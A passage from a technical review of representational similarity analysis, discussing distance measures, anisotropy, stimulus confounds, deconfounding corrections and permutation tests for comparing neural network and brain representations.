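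A high average similarity is weaker evidence of a problem. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a language model that keeps a running summary of the text in a fixed-size state. The final states for ten sentences on unrelated topics had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, compared with 0.453 for averages of the model's outputs. The similarities between final states varied by only about 0.00004. But RSA correlates distances, so their average and scale do not affect its result. The average of 0.9999 is therefore not enough to tell whether the states encode meaning, which depends on what the differences between the similarities reflect.

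### Do ranks solve the problem?

Zhelezniak and colleagues proposed a rank-based measure in 2019. As Timkey and van Schijndel describe the argument, if one treats the units of a word vector as a sample of observations, cosine similarity is practically the same as Pearson's correlation, which is sensitive to outliers. Spearman's correlation replaces the values with ranks, so even a value of 8,000 counts only as the highest rank. Papadimitriou and Prince chose Spearman distance for this reason.

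*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders to test when alternatives to cosine similarity help. It correlated each measure's scores for pairs of sentences with labels such as human similarity ratings. In ten encoders, no unit held more than 1% of the total variance, and the best alternative to cosine raised the correlation by only 0.001 on average. In the other nine, which included Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the best alternative raised it by 0.055, and using Spearman's correlation as the similarity measure raised it by 0.053.

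To test the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance. In the nine encoders with dominant units, the average correlation for cosine rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the best alternative's advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. In the other ten encoders, removing the top directions slightly lowered cosine's score, so those directions carried useful information.

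Ranks have disadvantages too. They can exaggerate tiny differences between units with similar values. The vectors (0.01, 0.02, 5) and (0.02, 0.01, 5) are almost identical, and their cosine distance is about 0.000004, but their Spearman distance is 0.5. Ranks also depend on the choice of axes. Rotating all the representations together leaves every Euclidean and cosine distance unchanged, but it mixes the units' values, which can change their ranks and therefore the Spearman distances.

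An alternative is to *standardise* each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over a large sample of tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched people's ratings of word pairs. Using ranks improved the match in every layer of all four models, but standardising often improved it more. Standardising requires a sample to estimate the means and standard deviations, and it gives every unit equal weight, even one that barely varies. Removing the directions with the most variance requires choosing how many to remove, and the results depended heavily on that number.

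These corrections changed a conclusion about the models. Earlier studies had found that the last layers matched human judgements of word meaning poorly, which suggested that these layers discard meaning as they specialise in predicting words. After standardisation, the later layers matched human judgements as well as the middle layers or better. The information was still there, but a few units had kept cosine similarity from reflecting it.

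### When does the choice make little difference?

Papadimitriou and Prince repeated their comparisons with human similarity ratings using Euclidean and cosine distance, and the results were almost identical to those with Spearman distance. This supports their conclusions about meaning, but they did not repeat the analyses of grammar or word frequency.

The result is also weak evidence about other layers, because it comes from the input embeddings, where Timkey and van Schijndel found few signs of dominant units. Removing the top unit from the input embeddings of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet left 99.9% of the variance in cosine similarity explained, though the figure for RoBERTa was 81%. A replication with vectors from a late layer would be a harder test.

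Agreement between measures is also less impressive when they are nearly the same measure. If every vector has length 1, then

squared Euclidean distance = 2 × cosine distance

so both measures put every pair in the same order, and any rank correlation between matrices gives the same score for both. Cosine and correlation distance are identical if each vector's values average zero. In Parupudi's study, swapping one for the other never changed a score by more than 0.0002. A researcher who reports the same result with all three has therefore carried out little more than one test. A check with Spearman distance, or with the largest units removed, would be more informative.

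### Noisy recordings need a different correction

Neuroscientists have a further problem because measurement noise makes distances too large. If two stimuli evoke exactly the same response, two noisy recordings of it will still differ, so the measured distance will be above zero. For squared Euclidean distance, the average result is

true squared distance + noise variance / number of repetitions

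where the noise variance is that of the difference between the two responses. If it is the same for every pair, Pearson's correlation removes the error along with any other constant. But the error varies if some stimuli have fewer repetitions, or if noise is correlated between stimuli presented close together.

*Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* describes simulated recordings that contained only noise, which had a correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring stimuli. One hypothesis grouped four stimuli as 1–2 and 3–4, and a rival grouped them as 1–3 and 2–4. Neither was true, but an analysis based on correlations between distance matrices favoured the first in about 77% of simulations.

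*Cross-validated distances* correct the error. The researcher measures the difference between two responses in each run of the experiment, then multiplies the differences from separate runs. The noise is independent across runs, so it averages out, and each hypothesis won half of the simulations. However, the estimate is less precise. With two runs and no true difference, its variance doubles.

A network that always produces the same activations for the same input has no measurement noise, so it doesn't need this correction. But a similar error can arise when researchers represent a word by its average vector over several sentences. The average depends on which sentences they picked, so words with fewer sentences will tend to lie too far from everything else. Mahalanobis distance also has a different meaning for a deterministic network, because neuroscientists usually rescale by the covariance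 of the noise, and there is none. Rescaling by the covariance of the representations instead is a form of whitening, which removes the variance weighting that distinguishes RSA from a probe.

### Which measure tracks what networks do?

Researchers who compare whole networks can also choose between RSA and quite different methods, such as regression from one network to another. Soni, Srivastava and colleagues reported in 2024 that the choice affects which networks appear to match the brain. The July 2026 version of their paper, cited in *Contravariance Theory*, is titled *Conclusions drawn from neural network to brain alignment depend strongly on the chosen similarity measure*. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) likewise found that the choice of measure affected which recurrent networks were closest to recordings from monkeys, and even whether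 the networks beat baselines made by modifying those recordings.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models to test whether pairs with similar representations also classified images similarly. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of points to fit another, tracked behaviour best and also separated trained from untrained networks well. Linear regression, which neuroscientists often use, matched behaviour only moderately.

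These results depend on what counts as behaviour. Bo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and compared the classifiers' outputs and mistakes, so they were judging similarity measures against probes. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* argues that the information available in a representation may have little to do with what the rest of the network uses, so it instead removes groups of units and tests whether similarity measures detect the resulting changes in performance.

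*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 24 similarity measures and six tests. Two tests check whether differences between representations correspond to differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four check whether a measure detects differences that are expected by design. For example, it should distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones, and it should find neighbouring layers more similar than distant ones. Klabunde and colleagues use several tests because there is no general ground truth for similarity. A measure that is good at recognising neighbouring layers may not be the best at predicting mistakes.

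### Can a principle pick the measure?

*Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* proposes that a measure should respond to changes that affect a network's behaviour and ignore those that do not. For a single layer, this suggests that the measure should ignore changes that do not affect the next layer's output.

Many transformers next apply layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean over its units and divides by its standard deviation. After this step, Euclidean distance orders pairs exactly as correlation distance does. Other models, including Llama, skip the subtraction and only rescale the vector's length, so Euclidean distance then orders pairs as cosine distance does. The architecture therefore gives a reason to prefer one measure.

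The match is incomplete, however. Normalisation usually also multiplies each unit by a learned weight, which can shrink a dominant unit before the next layer uses it. That layer then adds its output to the original, unnormalised vector, and the same output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Length can therefore affect later computation even if the next layer ignores it.

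A researcher could instead calculate distances after the next layer's weights have transformed the vectors. But an attention layer uses separate weights to set how much each position attends to the others and to determine what information is copied, and each set of weights gives different distances. A measure that ignored every difference a *retrained* next layer could undo would ignore too much. It would have to ignore all invertible linear transformations, and Kornblith and colleagues proved that this can make every representation look the same.

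## How much depends on the stimulus set?

For some sets of words, part of speech and word frequency give the same hypothesis matrix. If every noun in the stimulus set is common (*time*, *day*) and every verb is rare (*glean*, *wince*), two words share a part of speech exactly when both are common or both are rare. The two hypotheses then get the same RSA score, whatever the distance measure. Partial RSA cannot separate them either, because its formula becomes zero divided by zero.

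### When nouns are also frequent words

A researcher would probably notice a complete overlap, but a partial one can also produce a high score. Suppose a network represents only frequency, so that the distance between two words is 0 if both are common or both are rare, and 1 otherwise. The table shows how this network would score on part of speech with 50 nouns and 50 verbs. The last column gives the expected accuracy of a linear probe on held-out words with the same proportions.

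| Common nouns (of 50) | Common verbs (of 50) | RSA score for part of speech | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 45 | 5 | 0.64 | 90% |
| 40 | 10 | 0.35 | 80% |
| 25 | 25 | −0.01 | 50% |

In the second row, both methods seem to find part of speech in a network that does not represent it. The RSA score falls faster than the probe's as the overlap shrinks, because for two equal groups the correlation between the matrices is roughly the square of the correlation between the properties (0.8 in that row). Only the balanced set in the last row gives the right answer with either method.

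### Networks that rely on a single pixel

Researchers can balance stimuli for frequency because they know about it, but photographs contain many features that nobody has listed. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such features could make very different systems look alike, which it calls a *mimic effect*. A *modulation effect* occurs when the similarity score for the same two systems changes with the stimuli.

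The simplest demonstration uses two artificial systems and 100 points in two clusters. The similarity of two points depends on the distance between them in one system and on the angle between them, as seen from the origin, in the other. When the clusters are centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), they are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin, so the two similarity matrices correlate strongly. When the centres are (1, 1) and (8, 8), the clusters are still far apart but lie in the same direction, so the correlation is low.

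In the next experiment, Dujmović and colleagues trained one version of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories. They trained other versions on copies of the photographs in which one added pixel indicated the category, for example by always appearing in the same place on pictures of ships. These versions classified perfectly when the pixel was present and were near chance without it, while the version trained on ordinary photographs performed equally well either way.

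Dujmović and colleagues varied the positions of the pixels between conditions. In the "positive" condition, they searched for ten positions whose distances from one another correlated at more than 0.90 with the ordinary network's distances between categories. In the other two conditions, the correlation was near zero or negative. They then compared the last convolutional layer of each pixel network with that of the ordinary network. On images containing the pixel, the positive networks' similarity scores were about as high as a second ordinary network's would be. The other two groups scored much lower, and all three groups scored low without the pixel.

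The choice of test images probably helped the positive networks. Photographs in the same category produced very different activations, so Dujmović and colleagues used only the five per category that were closest to the category's average. This removed much of the variation within categories, which a network that uses only one pixel per category could not have matched.

Two further experiments compared networks with brains. The macaque experiment used 3,200 images in eight categories and replaced the single pixel with a 5 × 5 pixel patch. When the distances between patches followed the distances between the monkeys' responses, networks that relied on the patch matched the monkeys about as well as ordinary networks did. According to the supplement, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, the difference was not significant (*p* = .384).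 This comparison used only 28 pairs of categories, but when all 3,200 images were entered separately, the patch networks scored higher than the ordinary ones.

The recordings came from an earlier study, so the monkeys had seen the images without patches. Dujmović and colleagues in effect copied the monkeys' category distances into the networks' inputs. The result shows that a high score does not require shared features, but it gives little evidence of how often high scores arise without them when the images are natural.

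The final experiment addresses that objection. It used human brain scans for 92 images in six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects, and artificial objects. The pixel positions followed the hierarchy of categories instead of the brain data. Pixels for living things were closer to each other than to those for objects, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. These networks also matched the brain about as well as ordinary ones (*p* = .647), while networks with random pixel positions scored significantly lower. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two scores are equal, but the lower scores with random positions show that the arrangement mattered.

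Many real features could follow the same hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a system that used only texture could resemble one that used only shape. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found a confound of this kind in an existing data set or shown that one produced earlier results.

### Controlled or natural stimuli?

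The criticism is aimed at comparisons between two complex systems. Dujmović and colleagues approve of hypothesis-driven RSA, because each matrix then corresponds to a clearly defined hypothesis. A researcher can check an explicit matrix against its rivals in advance, as Dirani and Pylkkänen did, but only against rivals that someone has thought of. In the example above, the part-of-speech matrix was explicit, and the frequency network still scored 0.64.

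Published replies mostly concern a broader article in which the same group argued that neural networks are poor models of human vision and that uncontrolled comparisons hide this. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues quote and answer the commentaries in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*. Golan and colleagues had replied that controlled experiments carry the biases of the theories behind them, and that large sets of natural images allow a more general test but risk inconclusive results. Bowers and colleagues answered that natural image sets are not neutral either. They cite a commentary by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who found much lower RSA scores after manipulating the images in theoretically motivated ways.

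Love and Mok offered a different kind of evidence, from work in their laboratory. When researchers replaced a network's activations with a transformed version of the brain's response to the same image, the network still recognised objects better than chance. Bowers and colleagues point out that accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to under 2% in the other. They also argue that a confound could make this transfer possible, since a mapping might convert shape information in the brain into texture information in the network.

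The two sides agree more than the exchange suggests, since Golan and colleagues want models to account for both kinds of data. In RSA, a natural stimulus set can show that two matrices are similar, but attributing the similarity to a particular feature requires stimuli in which that feature varies separately from the others. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, recommend manipulating images for this purpose.

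### Can equivalent networks have different similarities?

Stimuli can also make equivalent systems look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) demonstrate this in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* with four units whose preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart around a circle. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus direction and the unit's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

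Take north, east, south and west as the stimuli, and let φ be the angle by which the preferred directions are turned away from them. For φ between 0 and 90 degrees, the representations of two neighbouring stimuli are

- north = (cos φ, 0, 0, sin φ)
- east = (sin φ, cos φ, 0, 0)

Both vectors have length 1, and their similarity (the dot product) is sin φ cos φ. This is 0 when the preferred directions line up with the stimuli and 0.5 when they lie halfway between them. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases. Subtracting the third unit from the first and the fourth from the second gives the stimulus's coordinates on the turned axes, and the readout's weights can turn these back to the original axes.

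Similarities change in this way when no rotation or reflection of the activation space converts the old representations into the new ones. Rotating the stimuli around the circle does not rotate the units' activations, because the units cut off negative values. The networks are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike, so φ may matter if a task gives north a special role.

The effect shrinks as more units cover the circle. With *n* units of the same tuning width, where *n* is a multiple of four, the similarity varies over a range of (2/*n*) tan(π/*n*), which is 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But narrower tuning makes the effect larger, and training can reduce the effective number of units. In some of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's simulations, 15 units settled into four preferred directions, and in others a penalty on activity silenced all but four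 units.

They also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. Among those with 15 active units, the similarity of two test images correlated at 0.76 with the size of the offset φ, while φ correlated at only 0.03 with the reconstruction error. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for linear networks: RSA reliably tracks what they compute only if constraints leave a single possible similarity matrix.

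Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth warn that the choice of test stimuli can hide or exaggerate the effect. In the four-unit model, opposite directions such as north and south always have a similarity of 0, so testing only those would hide the effect completely. The effect is largest for stimuli 90 degrees apart.

The comparison statistic can also hide this dependence on the stimulus set. Suppose a researcher tests whether neighbouring directions are closer together than opposite ones, using a model matrix with 0 for neighbouring pairs and 1 for opposite pairs. For any φ strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, the four neighbouring pairs are equally far apart and closer than the two opposite pairs, so the RSA score is exactly 1. At φ = 0, all six distances are equal and the correlation is undefined. The researcher would therefore see the same perfect score at every offset between 0 and 90 degrees but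 find no circular structure at 0, although the direction is equally easy to decode throughout.

### Stimuli that separate two hypotheses

The most direct remedy for a known confound is a stimulus set that combines the properties in every possible way. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) did this with generated images, running RSA on ten examples of each combination of features from a set in which the features were uncorrelated. The test images need not have the same correlations as the training images, so a researcher can train a network on images in which two features are correlated and then use a balanced set to find out which one it represents.

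Language is harder to balance, because changing a sentence's meaning usually changes its words. Lepori and McCoy generated sentences from templates. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) wrote 108 sentences by hand to separate shared words from shared meaning, and scanned the brains of 30 people reading them. The sentences form six sets of 18, each built around a base sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants add or replace words while keeping the structure, and others swap the roles, so that nearly the same words describe a different event.

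The 108 sentences make 5,778 pairs, but only 918 pairs fall within a set. The sentences in the other 84% mostly differ in vocabulary, so a model that ignores word order can still tell them apart. Over all pairs, averaged word vectors matched the brain's language areas as well as transformer language models did, with a difference of 0.001. The table gives the correlations within sets, after controlling for sentence length. The last column uses people's ratings of how similar the sentences are.

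| Model | Brain's language areas | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (mean of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Separate vector for each semantic role | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| Graph of relations between words | 0.047 | 0.533 |

Fodor and colleagues conclude that the brain is sensitive to sentence structure in a way that transformer representations are not, but they do not conclude that transformers lack information about structure. When they asked GPT-4 directly to rate the sentences within sets, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, higher than that of any model in the table.

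The negative scores partly reflect the design. One reviewer of *When word order matters* observed that sentences with more similar words seemed to have more different structures. If so, the stimulus set reverses the usual relationship between the two properties instead of making them independent, and a model of words alone will score below zero against anything that follows structure. The score of −0.204 would then be evidence that structure affects brain responses, but not evidence that words have no effect.

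Another reviewer objected that the vocabulary still varied within sets and suggested minimal pairs, such as "the boy kicked the ball" and "the ball kicked the boy". Fodor and colleagues replied that they wanted more natural sentences and a wider range of changes. A third reviewer asked for separate results for each type of pair, especially the swapped ones. Fodor and colleagues declined because the design was meant to compare the types, and smaller subsets would have less statistical power.

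The same reviewer noted that a transformer did best when the analysis included all pairs, and that two ways of comparing the same graphs gave correlations of opposite sign with the brain. The graph model also matched the visual cortex best, which suggests it may partly track how the sentences look. Fodor and colleagues therefore added a control for similarity in the visual cortex. This control lowered the transformers' scores far more than those of the model with semantic roles.

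Sentence length caused a less obvious problem. Fodor and colleagues had controlled for the difference in length between two sentences, but brain responses to any two long sentences were still unusually similar. A difference matrix cannot capture this, because it gives the same value to two long sentences as to two short ones, so they added a second matrix containing the length of the shorter sentence in each pair. The main results stayed much the same, but even a carefully designed stimulus set can leave a confound that the first control matrix misses.

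### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

When researchers cannot redesign the stimuli, they can try to remove part of their structure afterwards. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, subtract the similarities that the inputs already had:

corrected matrix = *K* − α*K*₀

Here *K* is the network's similarity matrix, *K*₀ is the similarity matrix of the raw inputs (pixels, for an image), and α is fitted by regression to leave as little of *K* unexplained as possible. For RSA, both matrices contain distances instead of similarities.

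In one demonstration, they compared the first layers of two image networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise. CKA was 0.99 for this pair, compared with 0.95 for a trained network and a further-trained version of it. Correcting for pixel similarity reversed the order, lowering the scores to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the related pair.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether RSA could distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks from scrambled ones. They divided each network into eight blocks of layers and scrambled the weights by adding noise or shuffling them.

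| Block | Ordinary RSA (noise / shuffled) | Corrected RSA (noise / shuffled) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% / 88% | 100% / 100% |
| 2 | 0% / 28% | 100% / 100% |
| 3 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 8% |
| 4 to 8 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The correction therefore solved the problem in the first two blocks but had almost no effect in the later ones. It assumes that input similarity affects the network's similarities linearly. Adding higher powers of input similarity to the regression improved the fit only slightly, mostly in deeper layers, so the linear assumption is unlikely to explain the failure in the later blocks.

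Subtracting pixel similarity cannot remove every stimulus confound. A single added pixel barely changes the distance between two photographs, so the correction would leave the mimic effect largely intact. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that the correction also cannot, in general, remove the effect they describe. When the stimuli are single words, the input may be only an arbitrary identifier for each word. All words are then equally far apart, so *K*₀ contains no information about frequency or length, and subtracting it cannot remove those confounds.

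### What would held-out stimuli mean for RSA?

Researchers normally test probes on held-out inputs, and new recordings of responses to old inputs are not an adequate substitute. If a decoder's training and test data contain different responses to the same picture, the decoder can succeed by recognising the picture. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) identifies 16 publications affected by this problem because they used a data set in which participants saw the same stimuli several times.

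But new stimuli do not remove a confound that they share with the old ones. The probe in the first table was 90% accurate on held-out words because common words were usually nouns in that set too. Dujmović and colleagues make the same point about cross-validation, which only splits up one data set, and every part of it may contain the confound.

Ordinary RSA fits no parameters, so it has no training stimuli to keep separate from the test stimuli. But a researcher could still hold out stimuli for other reasons. One is to check that a score does not depend on a few unusual items, which resampling the stimuli can also do. Another is to limit the effect of the researcher's own choices, by selecting the layer, distance measure and hypothesis matrix on one set of words and reporting the score on another. Neither would expose the frequency network, which would score about 0.64 on any new sample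 with the same proportions.

The third purpose is to break a suspected confound by changing the proportions, and here RSA is less sensitive than a probe. Suppose the second set reverses the first, with 5 common nouns and 45 common verbs. A probe trained on the first set has learned that common words are nouns, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. The RSA score stays at 0.64, because the matrices record only whether two words belong to the same group, not which group is common. RSA exposes the confound only if the second set contains equal numbers of common and rare words within each part of speech.

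## What does a permutation test rule out?

Even if a network's distances are unrelated to a hypothesis, the RSA score will rarely be exactly zero, because some stimuli will fit the hypothesis by chance. A *permutation test* estimates how high the score can get by chance. The researcher repeatedly shuffles which stimulus goes with which row of one matrix, and counts how often the shuffled score equals or beats the real one.

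### Shuffling stimuli instead of distances

The test has four steps:

1. Calculate the RSA score for the real matrices.
2. Put the stimuli of one matrix into a random order, moving each row together with its column.
3. Recalculate the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *K* times, then calculate

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (*K* + 1)

The formula adds one to both counts because the real order is one of the possible orders. If nothing connects the two matrices, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the *K* + 1 scores, so *p* is 0.05 or lower in at most 5% of experiments. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* used 5,000 shuffles, so its *p*-values could not fall below 1/5,001, about 0.0002.

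A very small stimulus set limits *p* more severely. The four words in the first worked example (*cat*, *elephant*, *eat* and *celebrate*) have 24 possible orders. But a 0/1 matrix depends only on which words share a group, and four words can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The split by part of speech scores 0.87, the split by length scores 0, and the remaining split scores −0.87. One order in three therefore scores as high as the real one, so *p* is about 1/3 however many times the researcher shuffles.

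Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) say in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that the test needs at least seven stimuli, because six have only 720 orders. Their software requires 20. But counting orders overstates the number of possible outcomes for a 0/1 matrix, because many orders produce the same matrix. Eight words in two groups of four have 40,320 orders but only 35 distinct splits, so *p* cannot go much below 0.03.

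The permutation test should move whole rows and columns of the distance matrix, because distances that share a stimulus are not independent. If *celebrate* has an unusual vector, it will be far from every other word, which raises *n* − 1 distances at once. Shuffling the distances individually would be wrong because it would not keep those distances together.

Suppose each distance in the network is *a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ, with one contribution from each stimulus, and each entry in the hypothesis matrix is *b*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ. Pearson's correlation between the matrices equals the correlation between *a* and *b* across the *n* stimuli. With 100 stimuli and no relation between *a* and *b*, shuffling the stimuli gives scores with a standard deviation of 0.10. Shuffling the 4,950 distances separately gives a standard deviation of 0.014, because this treats each distance as an independent observation. A researcher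 who shuffled the distances separately would find *p* < 0.05 in about 41% of experiments.

Ecologists know the correct procedure as the *Mantel test*. According to *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2011), Mantel introduced it in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. His score was the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries instead of a correlation. The choice doesn't affect *p*, because shuffling leaves each matrix's mean and variance unchanged, so both scores rank the shuffles the same way.

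### What does a small *p*-value mean?

The null hypothesis is that the matrices are unrelated. More exactly, it is that the stimuli are *exchangeable*, meaning every way of pairing the rows of one matrix with the rows of the other was equally likely. A small *p*-value is evidence against this hypothesis, but it does not identify the property responsible for the relation.

The network from the previous section that represents only word frequency scored 0.64 on part of speech when 45 of the 50 nouns and 5 of the 50 verbs were common. A permutation test would give this score the smallest *p*-value that the number of shuffles allows. Even with 32 common nouns and 18 common verbs, where the score is only 0.07, *p* would be about 0.01. The test is working correctly, because part of speech is related to frequency in these stimuli. It only rules out that the pairing of words and distances was a coincidence.

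*Statistical inference on representational geometries* calls a test against chance a low bar because stimuli that are physically very similar tend to be similar in every representation. Even very different representations therefore usually have positively correlated distances. The paper warns against the "single-model-significance fallacy" of treating a significant score as support for a particular model without comparing that model with others.

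A permutation test doesn't show whether one hypothesis fits a representation better than another. Nili and colleagues point out that shuffling simulates the case where neither hypothesis is related to the representation. To compare the two, a researcher needs to know how much their scores would differ if both fitted equally well. Two hypotheses can both have *p* = 0.0002 without differing significantly.

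### Which scores average zero?

A shuffled RSA score averages exactly zero if it is a correlation over pairs of different stimuli. Each pair is equally likely to land on any pair's position, so every entry of the shuffled matrix averages to the mean of the matrix, which Pearson's correlation subtracts. The same holds for Spearman's correlation, because shuffling only moves the ranks.

The centred kernel score behaves differently. Its formula for a two-way property was

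Σ λᵢ(*u*ᵢ·*y*)² / (√Σλᵢ² ‖*y*‖²)

where *y* holds the centred labels and *u*ᵢ and λᵢ are the kernel's eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Every term is a square, so luck can only push the score up.

To find the average, consider what shuffling does to the labels. The square of any one label averages ‖*y*‖²/*n*. Because the labels add up to zero, the product of two different labels averages −‖*y*‖²/(*n*(*n* − 1)). The entries of *u*ᵢ also add up to zero and their squares add up to one, so

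average of (*u*ᵢ·*y*)² = ‖*y*‖²/*n* + ‖*y*‖²/(*n*(*n* − 1)) = ‖*y*‖²/(*n* − 1)

Substituting this into the kernel score gives

average score = Σλᵢ / ((*n* − 1)√Σλᵢ²) = √*D* / (*n* − 1)

where *D* = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² is the *effective dimension*. It equals *r* if the stimuli spread equally in *r* directions, and it is close to 1 if one direction dominates. With 200 stimuli and an effective dimension of 50, the chance level is 0.036.

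The earlier two-feature example shows how kernel scores differ from ordinary RSA scores. Its four stimuli can be split into two pairs by feature A, by feature B, or by whether the two features agree. The kernel scores for these splits are 1.00, 0.01 and 0, which average 0.34. The formula gives the same average, because *D* is 1.02 and *n* − 1 is 3. The ordinary RSA scores are 1.00, −0.49 and −0.51, which average zero.

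The chance level is higher for a hypothesis that divides the stimuli into more classes. For two centred kernels with effective dimensions *D*₁ and *D*₂, the same argument gives a chance level of √(*D*₁*D*₂)/(*n* − 1). A matrix that groups stimuli into *c* equal classes has an effective dimension of *c* − 1. The table assumes 200 stimuli and a network with an effective dimension of 50.

| Compared with the network | Effective dimension | Average score by chance |
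|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 1 | 0.04 |
| Ten equal classes | 9 | 0.11 |
| Forty equal classes | 39 | 0.22 |
| Another network | 50 | 0.25 |

A kernel score of 0.2 would therefore be well above the average shuffled score for nouns against verbs, but slightly below the average for forty narrow word classes. Centring the distance matrices as Williams describes turns the RSA score into a kernel score, so the centred score also has a positive chance level. A researcher who centres the matrices should report the average shuffled score next to the real one.

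### Do wider and deeper networks look more alike?

This chance level affects the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, the hypothesis holds that neural networks trained on different kinds of data represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. One piece of evidence is that similarity scores between language models and vision models rise with the language model's ability. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested how much of this rise comes from the way similarity is scored.

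They identify two causes of inflation. One is width, the number of units in a layer. If two representations consist of independent noise with *d* units each, their effective dimensions are roughly *dn*/(*d* + *n*), and the formula above gives an average linear CKA of about *d*/(*d* + *n*). This average is 0.5 when there are as many units as stimuli and approaches 1 as the networks get wider. Real representations usually have a lower effective dimension than noise, so their chance level is lower too.

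The other cause is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so the highest score expected by chance is higher. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated networks with between 2 and 128 layers each and found that the maximum rose with the number of layers. Correcting each pair of layers separately did not solve the problem, because the maximum of many corrected scores is still inflated.

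Their cure is to permute the whole analysis. In each round, they shuffle the inputs of one network, apply the same shuffle to all its layers, recalculate the scores for all pairs of layers, and keep the maximum. This gives a distribution of maxima against which to judge the real one. They then take a threshold τ, normally the 95th percentile, and convert the real score *s* into

calibrated score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

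or zero if *s* is below τ. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. They recommend at least 200 shuffles.

Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of vision and language models for the main test. They used fewer models for Procrustes similarity because of the computation it requires. The table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's ability before and after calibration. *Nearest-neighbour overlap* is the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that two networks have in common.

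| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The trend in linear CKA weakened considerably but did not disappear. Unbiased CKA leaves out the diagonal of each kernel, which already removes most of the effect of width on the average score, so its fall from 0.65 to −0.01 is probably due more to the search over layers. Nearest-neighbour overlap has a chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1), where *k* is the number of neighbours. This is about 0.01 here and does not depend on width, so calibration barely affected the overlap. Gröger and colleagues conclude that inputs increasingly have the same neighbours in different networks, but find little evidence that the overall geometry converges.

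The *p*-values alone would not have shown this difference. All 204 pairs of models had significant scores on both kinds of measure, and most had a *p*-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. This showed that each pair of models had something in common, but the argument was about whether the amount increased. Raw scores can also mislead. With a version of CKA that counts only very close points, raw scores were near 1.0, but most pairs did not differ significantly from chance.

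RSA was an exception. Gröger and colleagues report in their appendix that RSA scores for random data stayed near zero at every width, although in the main text they count RSA among the geometric measures and expect the chance level of measures based on all pairwise distances to rise with width. The calculation above explains the near-zero scores, since their version of RSA is Spearman's correlation over pairs of different stimuli. They do not report how calibration affects the trend in RSA scores between vision and language models.

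All of these experiments compare networks with networks. In hypothesis-driven RSA, one side is a fixed matrix, so width doesn't raise the average score unless the researcher centres the matrices. Searching through layers still raises it. If twelve layers gave independent scores, at least one would have *p* < 0.05 by chance in 46% of experiments. Real layers resemble one another, which lowers this figure by an unknown amount. To account for the resemblance, the researcher can permute the whole analysis, shuffling the hypothesis matrix once per round, scoring it at every layer, and recording the maximum. If the search also covered several distance measures, each round has to cover them too.

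### Stimuli that come in groups

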